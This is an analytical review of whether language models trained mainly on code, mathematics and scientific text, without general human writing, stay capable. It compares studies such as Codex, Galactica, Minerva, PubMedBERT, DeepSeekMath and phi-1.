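A model can predict source code well without being good at the tasks people give it. Much of a source file consists of brackets, indentation, keywords and names that are easy to predict from the nearby code. A programming benchmark usually starts with a request in English, and the program the model writes either passes the tests or fails.

HumanEval, which the Codex team wrote, has 164 such problems. In one, the program must sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. If a model confuses even positions with odd ones, its program may have just one wrong digit, which would hardly change the average loss but would make the program fail. Knowledge of English could therefore matter a good deal on HumanEval while barely affecting the loss that Luo and colleagues measured.

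Models with nearly the same test loss can differ by a few points in programming ability. Code Llama compares two versions of its 13-billion-parameter model, one of which was also trained to fill in missing code. Their test losses differed by only 0.001, but the version without that training solved 57.9% of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, compared with 54.6% for the other. The paper also reports that adding ordinary text seemed to improve MBPP scores in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures.

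*Code Llama: Open Foundation Models for Code* offers some further evidence that understanding English matters. It reports that after extra training on Python, Code Llama became slightly worse at the easier problems in APPS, a collection from programming interviews and contests. For these problems, the paper says, understanding the question is often harder than writing the program. However, only the 34-billion-parameter model got worse. With five attempts per problem, its score on introductory problems fell from 32.8% to 28.9%, while the two smaller models improved. The extra training had the same 15% share of text as before, so this was not really a test of removing text.

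The benefit of ordinary text probably depends on how much English the task contains. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) retrained existing code models under the same conditions. Natural language was important for summarising code in English. But among models with one type of architecture, the best at generating code from English descriptions had been pretrained without natural language.

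*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) reports results on recognising programs that solve the same problem, a task that needs almost no English. Adding English descriptions to the training data changed average scores by less than a point, helping on rewritten programs and slightly hurting on the originals. The experiment used continued pretraining, so the result does not apply directly to a model that has never seen ordinary text.

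English is also a poor substitute for code. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection with only 8% GitHub code, solved about as many HumanEval problems as a Codex model with 300 million parameters. The Codex models started from GPT models, so they had also been trained on text. If a developer has to choose between more code and more general text for a coding model, this result strongly favours code.

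### How pure is pure code?

Even a model trained only on code learns some English, because programmers write comments, function descriptions, error messages and documentation. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, trained PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on 254 gigabytes of code in 12 programming languages. It predicted C code better than every other model they tested, including Codex. The paper lists PolyCoder's knowledge of natural language as "Learned from comments in the code".

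Code datasets may contain quite a lot of English. The training set that Luo and colleagues used includes 15 billion tokens of Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with written explanations, and 13 billion tokens of HTML, the format of web pages. If English made up an illustrative 5% of the code in one of their 128-billion-token runs, the model would train on 6.4 billion tokens of English, about as much as Hernandez and colleagues used for their entire English pretraining. Adding ordinary text might help such a model little because it has already learned enough English from the code.

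The studies therefore test different exclusions, most of them fairly mild.

| Study | What the model with less text still had | Exclusion it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Comments, notebooks, some web pages | Nearly all natural language outside the field |
| Hui and colleagues | Any text inside the code data, and possibly a general starting model | Text and mathematics, perhaps only late in training |
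| Codex | Comments and descriptions in Python files | All natural language outside the field |
| *Code Llama* | 8% text about code, 7% ordinary text | Most general text, but no category completely |
| *DeepSeek-Coder* | 10% English text about code, 3% general Chinese text | Nearly all general web text |

The coding results are encouraging for a developer who wants to leave out ordinary web pages and books. They provide very little evidence about leaving out all human language, because none of these teams reports removing the comments from the code. A model trained on code without comments might still do well when the task is given as a formula or a set of tests, but it would have had little chance to learn what an English request means. Leaving out human-written code would be even more restrictive, and these experiments don't measure how much capability a model would lose as a result.

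Code data from GitHub also contains information about people. Hui and colleagues included pull requests, which are proposals to change a program and often come with discussion among its developers. A STEM AI developer who wanted to keep human behaviour out of the training data would have to remove those discussions, and perhaps code comments too.

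## Science-only training against continued training of a general model

Starting from a general model did little or nothing to improve coding ability once code was plentiful. In 2022, Meta trained Galactica from scratch on scientific text, while Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its general language model, on mathematics.

### Galactica

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five models with 125 million to 120 billion parameters, trained on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. Scientific papers supplied 83% of the tokens, code 7%, encyclopedias and other reference material 6.5%, databases 2%, and filtered web pages 1%. The databases included small samples of known molecules and proteins. The corpus therefore excludes nearly all general web text, but its encyclopedias contain plenty of prose about people.

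The models were trained on about 4.25 passes through this corpus, or 450 billion tokens. Loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes, in line with a later scaling law for repeated data, and the largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters should have 2.4 trillion tokens. Galactica had less than a fifth of that, even counting repeats. Taylor and colleagues chose 120 billion parameters because that was the largest size that would run on a single server, and they acknowledge leaving much more scientific text unused.

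Chinchilla is a useful general model to compare with Galactica because the two used fairly similar amounts of compute. By the 6ND estimate, the largest Galactica model used about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 55% of Chinchilla's total. The Galactica paper's main results give both models' scores on 19 MMLU subjects, nearly all in science and mathematics. Galactica scored higher on 7 and Chinchilla on 12. The unweighted averages are 48.7% for Galactica, 51.2% for Chinchilla and 46.8% for Gopher, which used more compute than Galactica.

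That is a small deficit for a model with about half the compute and almost no web text, but the test conditions differed. Taylor and colleagues mixed 358 million tokens of task examples into Galactica's pretraining, including 31 million tokens of multiple-choice questions (none from MMLU). The general models were instead given five examples in each prompt. Two of Galactica's seven wins also used the score of the 30-billion-parameter model, because it had done better than the largest one.

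Galactica's weakest results were in school subjects. It scored 69.4% in high-school biology, compared with Chinchilla's 80.3%, and 41.2% in high-school statistics, compared with 58.8%. Yet it led Chinchilla by 11 points in college mathematics. Taylor and colleagues suspect that Galactica's corpus was biased towards graduate-level knowledge because it consisted mostly of papers, with only a few billion tokens of more basic material. Adding more textbooks might fix this without any general web text.

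The Galactica paper's abstract also reports that Galactica outscored Chinchilla on mathematical MMLU, by 41.3% to 35.7%. Galactica reached that score by writing out its working in a special format before answering, which it had been trained to do on worked solutions. Without the format it scored 35.8%, level with Chinchilla, which did not use it. The gain therefore seems to come from this way of answering, not from leaving out general text.

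Taylor and colleagues were more surprised by the results on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of mostly non-scientific language tests. Galactica averaged 45.3%, ahead of two larger general models, OPT (42.6%) and BLOOM (42.2%). Training on scientific prose evidently gives a model considerable skill with ordinary language. But OPT and BLOOM were poor at science too, so Galactica may have led partly because they were weak models. Taylor and colleagues think the developers of earlier open models gave too little attention to filtering their data.

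Meta withdrew Galactica's public demo within days of its November 2022 release, after researchers showed that it produced false but authoritative-sounding scientific text, sometimes with invented references. Weights & Biases' *Galactica*, an announcement of the model, notes only that the demo was paused. The model card, Hugging Face's *galactica 120b* (2022), warns against production use without safeguards because language models can make things up. When Taylor and colleagues tested the largest model on passages from real papers, it named the right reference 36.6% of the time. General models of the period also invented facts, so the episode is weak evidence about how much capability a model loses without general text.

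### Minerva

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google made Minerva by continuing to train PaLM. General text made up 5% of the new training mixture, and the rest was split about evenly between web pages containing mathematical notation and arXiv papers. These two technical sources contained 38.5 billion tokens, none of which PaLM had seen in pretraining. Llemma and DeepSeekMath were later made in a similar way, by continuing to train existing models.

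| Model | General pretraining (tokens) | Scientific or mathematical training (tokens) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica 30B | None | 450 billion | 12.7% |
| Galactica 120B | None | 450 billion | 20.4% |
| PaLM 62B | About 780 billion | None | 4.4% |
| Minerva 62B | About 780 billion | 109 billion | 27.6% |
| PaLM 540B | About 780 billion | None | 8.8% |
| Minerva 540B | About 780 billion | 26 billion | 33.6% |

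Counting PaLM's pretraining, Minerva 62B used about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, almost the same as Galactica 120B, and scored 7 points higher with half the parameters. This is a much better-matched comparison than the usual one between the two largest models. Minerva 540B scored 13 points higher than Galactica 120B, but it used about eight times as much compute.

The gap was smaller on science questions. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that Minerva 62B scored 53.9% on the STEM subjects in MMLU, one point below Chinchilla. Galactica was 2.5 points below Chinchilla on a slightly different selection of subjects. At equal compute, Minerva, which started from a general model, was clearly better than Galactica at competition mathematics and at most a little better at science questions.

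General pretraining alone did badly on MATH, where Galactica 30B beat PaLM 540B with about 3% of the compute. If a developer can use only general text or only scientific text, scientific text is clearly the better choice for this kind of work. Developers who don't exclude general data can use both, and the second stage takes little additional compute once the general model exists. Continued training on 26 billion tokens added about 3% to the compute already spent on PaLM 540B and raised its MATH score from 8.8% to 33.6%.

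The comparison cannot separate the benefit of PaLM's general pretraining from that of Minerva's mathematical data. Those data included 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, whereas Galactica's corpus had only about a billion tokens from the web on any subject. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the pages for leaked test problems and found none, but many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites. Step-by-step solutions to school problems are what a model needs for MATH, and research papers contain few of them. Galactica's training also had to cover all the sciences, while Minerva's second stage concentrated on mathematical text.

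The two projects also differed in architecture, tokeniser and training settings. A fair test would train a model from scratch on Galactica's corpus plus Minerva's web pages, or continue PaLM's training on Galactica's corpus, but neither team did this. Google also could not sensibly have trained Minerva 62B from scratch on its 38.5 billion technical tokens, less than one token per parameter.

### The vocabulary argument in biomedicine

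Biomedical researchers had already debated whether to start from general models, though the models were much smaller then. Most followed BERT, which Google trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia and books. BioBERT's developers started with BERT's parameters and continued training on abstracts and papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. SciBERT's developers started from random parameters. According to *MedMCQA* (2022), they used 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest in computer science.

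Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed text alone. They report that it substantially outperformed models first trained on general text across a new benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets. The tasks included finding the names of diseases and genes, identifying relations between them and answering yes-or-no questions.

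Much of the PubMedBERT paper's case for science-only training rests on the vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments that a tokeniser can use. BioBERT took its vocabulary of about 30,000 entries from BERT, whose developers had built it from Wikipedia and books. It has entries for "diabetes" and "insulin", but splits "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven (ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e). These fragments have no biomedical meaning, so the model must use capacity and training to reassemble them. PubMedBERT's vocabulary includes "naloxone" and "acetyltransferase" as whole words, and SciBERT's splits "acetyltransferase" into only two pieces.

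Gu and colleagues added that further training may never completely undo a poor starting point, an idea close to ossification. They also doubted that biomedicine needed transfer from other text, since PubMed had over 30 million abstracts and was gaining more than a million a year.

PubMedBERT and BioBERT differ in both starting point and vocabulary, so PubMedBERT's lead does not prove that general text did any harm. *MedicalBERT* (2025) starts from BERT's parameters but uses a custom biomedical vocabulary, which its developers aligned with BERT's original tokeniser. A developer can therefore keep a general model and still fix at least part of the vocabulary problem.

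Larger general corpora have further weakened the case for science-only training. BERT's training data contained little biomedical writing, but many newer general models are trained on a great deal of it. A model trained on thousands of occurrences of "acetyltransferase" can presumably learn that the word's seven pieces belong together, even if this remains inefficient. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) note in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* that ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, was trained on web pages, code and scientific literature, and that such mixtures commonly include PubMed. They compared several models on 11 English biomedical tasks. The last column of the table below averages the six tasks from BigBIO, a collection of biomedical datasets.

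| Model | Training | All 11 tasks | Six BigBIO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | General | 74.9 | 76.8 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only, from scratch | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| BioClinical-ModernBERT | General, then biomedical and clinical | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| Touchent and de la Clergerie, base | General, then biomedical and clinical | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Touchent and de la Clergerie, large | General, then biomedical and clinical | 78.7 | 79.8 |

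The newest models that were first trained on general text have the best overall averages, but PubMedBERT, which dates from 2020, still leads on the six BigBIO tasks. It trails most on a clinical task with long documents, where it scored 52.0 and the new base model scored 61.9. PubMedBERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, while the newer models can process 8,192. Without that task, its average is within 0.2 points of the new base model's. The newer models' lead is therefore probably due more to architecture than to general text.

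The French results favour training from scratch a little more clearly. DrBERT's developers trained it from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text, while Touchent and de la Clergerie had earlier built CamemBERT-bio by further training a general French model. DrBERT averaged 50.1 on eight tasks and CamemBERT-bio 38.3, although CamemBERT-bio scored higher on both tasks that involved picking out medical terms. Touchent and de la Clergerie blame its low average on its 512-token limit, but DrBERT has the same limit. ModernCamemBERT, a newer general French model, scored 56.7 before any biomedical training, so a better architecture again mattered more than the choice between the two older models.

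These are all small models that developers fine-tune for narrow tasks, such as labelling diseases in a sentence. Good results on such tasks do not show that a science-only model could plan an experiment or follow a long argument.

### Medical models that fail to beat their base models

Developers of larger medical models have mostly chosen continued pretraining, and each new general model tends to get a medical version soon afterwards. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the extra medical training helps. They compared each of ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general model it was built from.

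Earlier evaluations often used one prompt for every model. Language models are sensitive to the wording and examples in a prompt, so a prompt that suits a medical model can make the general model it was trained from look worse than it is. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model on validation data, then tested whether the remaining differences could be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better than their general counterparts in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and significantly worse in 56.7%.

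After both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the task itself, the medical models had a slight advantage in accuracy on medical knowledge questions, averaging 1.6%, but none on clinical notes. The lack of advantage on clinical notes may be because much of the adaptation data came from PubMed articles, which look very different from a doctor's hurried notes.

These findings seem to contradict Minerva's large gains from further training. The most likely explanation is that PaLM had not seen Minerva's mathematical data, whereas the general models in the medical study may already have trained on much of the same medical literature. Jeong and colleagues raise this possibility, but the developers of those general models disclosed too little about their data to confirm it. They also mention that Llama-3-8B outscored an older 70-billion-parameter medical model on a public leaderboard of medical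 tests.

The study includes no models trained from scratch, so it does not directly test whether general text is necessary. But its findings imply that a science-only developer faces stronger competition. If a general model has already learned most of the medical literature, a specialist model cannot outperform it just by training on that literature. A developer who continues training general models also benefits from each new one, while a science-only developer has to pay for a new pretraining run. Even for small BERT-style models, *An Experimental Evaluation of Transformer-based Language Models in the Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes training from scratch as requiring extremely large amounts of data and computation.

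### Dividing compute between general and specialised training

Most studies of continued pretraining leave out the cost of the general model because somebody has already paid for it. A developer who has to pay for both stages must decide how much of each to buy. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied this choice at Apple. They sorted web text by subject into 16 clusters, trained one model on all of them for D tokens, then made 16 copies and trained each copy on one cluster for D′ tokens. The total cost is therefore

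D + 16D′

tokens. A router sends each test question to the copy that specialises in the nearest cluster.

For models with 1.3 billion parameters and total budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens, skipping the shared stage gave much worse results than either splitting later or spending the whole budget on one general model. This is weaker evidence against training from scratch than it appears, because without a shared stage each specialist gets only a sixteenth of the budget. At 360 billion tokens, that is 22.5 billion tokens, or about 17 per parameter. With the same budget, a specialist that splits off after 120 billion shared tokens trains on 135 billion in total.

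Both specialists are trained on about the same amount of text from their own cluster, because a sixteenth of the shared data comes from that cluster. The shared stage therefore adds only text from outside the cluster and more training, which helped a lot when the domain supplied only 17 tokens per parameter.

A shared training stage stopped being necessary when the domain supplied more data. Seto and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on a total budget of up to 200 billion tokens. Without a shared stage, each specialist had about 100 tokens per parameter from its own cluster, and the specialists together did better than a single general model. In another experiment, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on two clusters and 90 billion tokens. Giving more of the budget to the shared stage mostly raised loss when the clusters were dissimilar, but helped when they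 were similar. These findings agree with the transfer results for Python.

For a bigger budget, equal to 720 billion tokens for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the optimal amount of shared training under the fitted scaling law was 340 billion tokens, or 47% of the total. For a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the same compute, it was 220 billion, nearly two thirds of the tokens that the compute allowed. Seto and colleagues trained specialists at the smaller size using the optimal split and compared them with a general model trained on the whole budget. The specialists had lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, scoring 9.92 against the general model's 11.01 on arXiv papers and 7.25 against 7.90 on papers from PubMed Central.

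A STEM AI developer cannot use these percentages to decide how much general text to train on. The shared stage saves compute because 16 specialists start from it. Seto and colleagues write that a developer with only one target domain should train on that domain for as long as data are available, but their main experiments do not test this. Science is too varied to count as one cluster, so a developer could train the shared stage on a mixture of all the sciences and then specialise in chemistry or mathematics, without any general text. The clusters in this study all came from general web text, so it is unclear how well a purely scientific shared stage would work.

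Developers of large scientific models still tend to start from general ones. Intern-S1, which Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, began with Qwen3, Alibaba's general language model, and a separate vision model. Its developers then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. That stage used 11 times as many tokens as Galactica's entire training run. The team started from a general model despite having trillions of scientific tokens, but reusing Qwen3 also saved the cost of pretraining. Because Intern-S1 was not trained from scratch, its scores do not show how well the same scientific data would have worked without a general model as the starting point.

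## Which data teach a language model mathematics

Minerva's lead over Galactica could have come from its general starting model or its mathematical web pages. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the starting model the same and changed the mathematical data. They made this comparison while developing a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

### Mining mathematics from the web

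The team built its corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It trained a small, fast classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical pages, and 500,000 ordinary web pages. The classifier ranked 40 billion pages, and the team kept the highest-ranked ones, which totaled 40 billion tokens.

This first round missed many pages that looked unlike those in OpenWebMath. To find them, the team listed the websites from which the classifier had already picked over 10% of the pages. They manually marked the sections that contained mathematics, such as the question pages of MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, and added the missed pages from those sections to the classifier's training examples for the next round. After four rounds the corpus held 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as much web mathematics as Minerva had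 used. The team also removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem, though this filter does not catch paraphrases.

Shao and colleagues compared corpora by training a separate copy of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each one for 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller corpora many times.

| Corpus | Size (tokens) | Approximate passes | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
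| No further training | None | None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv papers) | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| ArXiv-RedPajama (arXiv papers only) | 28.0 billion | 5 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (web pages, papers, code) | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web pages) | 120.2 billion | 1 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

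The final 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model was trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 56% came from the new corpus, 20% from GitHub code, 10% from arXiv, 10% from ordinary web text and 4% from mathematical code. Before post-training, it scored 36.2% on MATH, compared with 33.6% for Minerva 540B and 25.3% for the 34-billion-parameter version of Llemma, an open model trained on Proof-Pile-2. But DeepSeekMath started from DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, which was built from a general model, so its score does not show how much mathematics a model trained from scratch could learn from the mined pages.

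### Research papers on their own

Training on the arXiv papers barely improved the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on these tests. Repetition is unlikely to explain this, because training went through OpenWebMath twice as many times as ArXiv-RedPajama and still produced much higher scores. Shao and colleagues also trained a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, on 40 billion tokens from each arXiv corpus. Its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and to 11.1% with ArXiv-RedPajama. It also got worse at turning written proofs into computer-checkable ones.

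A developer who allowed only research literature would therefore keep the least effective of these sources and discard the most effective. Papers are probably the least effective because they contain few worked solutions, which may also partly explain why Galactica performs worse than Minerva.

The result is narrower than it sounds, though. None of the tests asked for research mathematics, where papers should help most. Shao and colleagues also caution that papers might be useful to larger models or in combination with other data. Their own table gives some support for a combined effect. Proof-Pile-2 contains OpenWebMath plus papers and mathematical code, and it produced higher scores than OpenWebMath alone, even though web pages supplied only four sevenths of the training. (The code or the smaller number of repeats could also be responsible.)

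### General text or code before mathematics

Shao and colleagues trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare general text with code as preparation for mathematics. Some copies trained on 400 billion tokens of either general text or code, then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Another trained on the code and mathematics together, and another on mathematics alone. The last two columns give scores when the model could write Python programs to solve problems.

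| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| General text | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Code | 5.9% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

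Without Python, nearly all the improvement came from training on mathematics. Adding 400 billion tokens of general text beforehand raised the total compute nearly fourfold, but lowered the GSM8K score by 1.4 points and raised the MATH score by only 1.3. However, every copy of the model had already been through general pretraining, so the experiment measures the value of more general text, not the effect of having none.

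Code was slightly better preparation than general text, and Shao and colleagues conclude that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. The evidence is thin when the model cannot use Python. The difference on GSM8K was 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, since the test has 1,319 problems and both scores were near 20%. Each kind of training was also run only once. The gains with Python are much larger, but a model that has practised programming should be better at solving problems with programs.

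The model trained on a mixture of code and mathematics had the best results when it could use Python, but the worst of the four mathematics-trained models when it could not. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model this small cannot absorb both subjects at once. The order of training may also matter, since the two-stage models trained on pure mathematics last. That final stage weakened their programming. The model trained first on code solved 25.0% of HumanEval problems after the code stage, but only 12.2% after the mathematics stage. The mixed model solved 29.3%.

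### Does code teach reasoning?

Many developers believe that code improves reasoning in general. If they are right, code could give a STEM AI some of what other models get from ordinary text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested the idea on models with 374 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and GitHub code. In one set of runs they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from zero to 90%. In another they fixed the web text at 132 billion tokens and added code until it made up half the data. They trained five models on each mixture, each with a different random seed.

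Code improved arithmetic in both designs, especially with longer numbers. With the total amount of training data fixed, scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The test is a weak measure of calculation, because the questions were multiple choice and some of the wrong options for a five-digit multiplication were words such as "banana".

Code also helped models translate English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with familiar parts in new positions. On the harder sentences, in the version of the task with simpler formulas, a line fitted to the results rises by about 15 percentage points as the training data goes from no code to all code. The models had become better at working out which word filled which role. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had only learned to balance brackets, and found that code had little effect on bracket balancing.

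The same models became worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at understanding hints in conversation and at general knowledge. This happened even when the amount of web text stayed fixed, so a shortage of English cannot be the whole explanation. Across BIG-bench, more code made results more uneven and improved the tasks that benefited most. The average did not change significantly on multiple-choice tasks with total data fixed, the case for which Petty and colleagues give full statistics. For a STEM AI, losing the ability to understand conversational hints may even be welcome, but losing general knowledge would be harmful if it extends to science.

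Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained larger models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. They separated "pure" code, meaning programs without comments or explanations, from pages that mix code with prose. They then kept the mixed pages but replaced the pure code with more of everything else. In their main comparison, the model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it.

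The raw scores for four other models suggest a smaller effect. On average across the mathematics tests, the models without pure code scored 0.9 to 2.1 points higher than their counterparts with code. They led by 2.8 to 7.4 points on a set of 500 MATH problems, but all four did worse than their counterparts on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. In the main comparison, code had lowered the OlympiadBench score by 47%. Removing the mathematical data instead of the code lowered scores by 13 to 16 points on average.

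Removing code made room for more mathematics, so a better score means that code was less useful for mathematics than the data that replaced it, not that code harms reasoning. This is compatible with DeepSeek's experiment, in which adding code without removing any mathematics produced a small gain.

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from explanations mixed in with it. This is plausible, but they kept pages that mix the two in every model's training data, so they never measured what those pages contribute. They got more direct evidence by changing the mathematical data. They trained a classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to select mathematical documents with a code-like layout, typically solutions with numbered steps, intermediate goals and checks. In relative terms, replacing some of the other mathematics with these documents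 raised the average mathematics score by 17.56% and the MATH score by 23.17%, but lowered the GSM8K score by 6.29%. The selected documents were also about five times as long as the originals, so layout may not be the only cause.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered code to find out which of its features matter. They fine-tuned existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming questions and answers, in 3,331 runs. In different versions of the data, they gave variables meaningless names, shuffled the comments, removed the spaces, or replaced the program with pseudocode, a flowchart or a list of steps in English.

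Changes to structure hurt performance more than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and coding. Some of this gap may come from the English steps, which count as a structural change and generally did worst. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, and even code with misleading comments remained competitive. These results are mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove the English from code, but all these models had already learned English in pretraining. A model that had not might depend much more on comments.

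Fine-tuning on code, alone or mixed with prose, gave the best result on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. Chance would give 50%, because two of the four options included code and the other two were prose alone and no fine-tuning. However, the code and prose examples came from different collections of questions, so the advantage may partly reflect the questions rather than the format.

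### Tracing answers back to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked backwards from a model's answers to its training data. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

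I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a document, θ are the model's parameters, and f can be the log-probability the model gives its answer. The last term measures how the loss on the document changes with each parameter. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the overall training loss, and the first term converts the resulting change in parameters into a change in f. A high score means giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

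The team scored how much each of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for reasoning questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned a method and were not looking up answers.

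Many of the influential documents explain that method. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that explained how to compute a slope, in code or in mathematics. These documents included a JavaScript function and an exam question with its solution.

Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings for reasoning about ten times as often as their share of the data would predict. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as predicted, and mathematical text and arXiv papers were also important. But Ruis and colleagues found similar patterns at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the answers less likely, so Stack Exchange's unusually large effect on reasoning is not always helpful. The estimates leave out fine-tuning and cover only a small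 sample of the pretraining data, which may have missed rare but important documents.

Much of the useful material seems to be explanations written for learners, like the homework-help pages in Minerva's data. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) reports that web text strictly filtered for educational value maintained or improved accuracy on science questions, but the models had at most 1 billion parameters and were not tested on mathematics. None of these studies sorted documents by intended reader, so it is unknown how much of a model's mathematical ability depends on teaching material.

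A filter that accepted papers and bare code but rejected forums would probably remove much of this material. Human-written textbooks with worked examples could replace some of it, and only the stricter exclusions would remove them. Forum threads are a harder case because each records what someone misunderstood and how others tried to correct them. This may be part of why threads are useful for learning mathematics, but it is also the kind of information about people that a STEM AI is supposed to lack.

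## Synthetic textbooks written by general models

A general language model can write textbooks much faster than people can. Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train small models on such textbooks. Their high scores in coding and mathematics at first seem encouraging for a STEM AI.

### How phi-1 learned Python

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs. The team argues that most public code teaches programming badly because many files make no sense without other files, contain only settings, or bury an algorithm in poorly documented functions. They therefore built three datasets of their own.

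The first was a selection of existing code, drawn from 35 billion tokens of Python files and pages from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples by how much they would teach a beginner. A small classifier learned to predict those ratings and picked out about 6 billion tokens.

GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, wrote the other two. One was a set of Python textbooks, just under a billion tokens, that mixed explanations with code. Language models tend to repeat the same few lessons, so the prompts varied the topic and the intended reader. The other was a set of about 880,000 exercises, under 180 million tokens, each of which describes a function in English and then gives the code.

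phi-1 made about eight passes through the selected code and the textbooks, slightly over 50 billion tokens in all, and then trained on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems. StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, and GPT-3.5 itself solved 47%. By the 6ND estimate, StarCoder used over 200 times as much compute as phi-1. (The estimate for phi-1 leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on training the teacher.)

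The textbooks contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a smaller version of the model with 350 million parameters, selecting better code raised the HumanEval score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, a gain of four problems. Training on the exercises then raised it to 45%.

### Doubts about the benchmark

The exercises have the same form as HumanEval problems, so GPT-3.5 may have seen HumanEval, or problems much like it, and reproduced them for the student model. Gunasekar and colleagues ran three checks for this.

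The researchers first searched for exercises that shared 13 consecutive words with a HumanEval problem and found four matches, all false alarms. This test misses paraphrases, so they also measured similarity in meaning and program structure, removed the exercises closest to HumanEval and retrained the model. With over 40% of the exercises removed, it still scored 45.1%, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with a helpful prompt.

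That result rebuts the claim that phi-1 simply copied its exercises, but its lead over StarCoder came almost entirely from problems that resembled them. Under the broadest definition of similarity, 48 HumanEval problems had no close match among the original exercises. Of these, phi-1 solved 14, the retrained model 13 and StarCoder 15.

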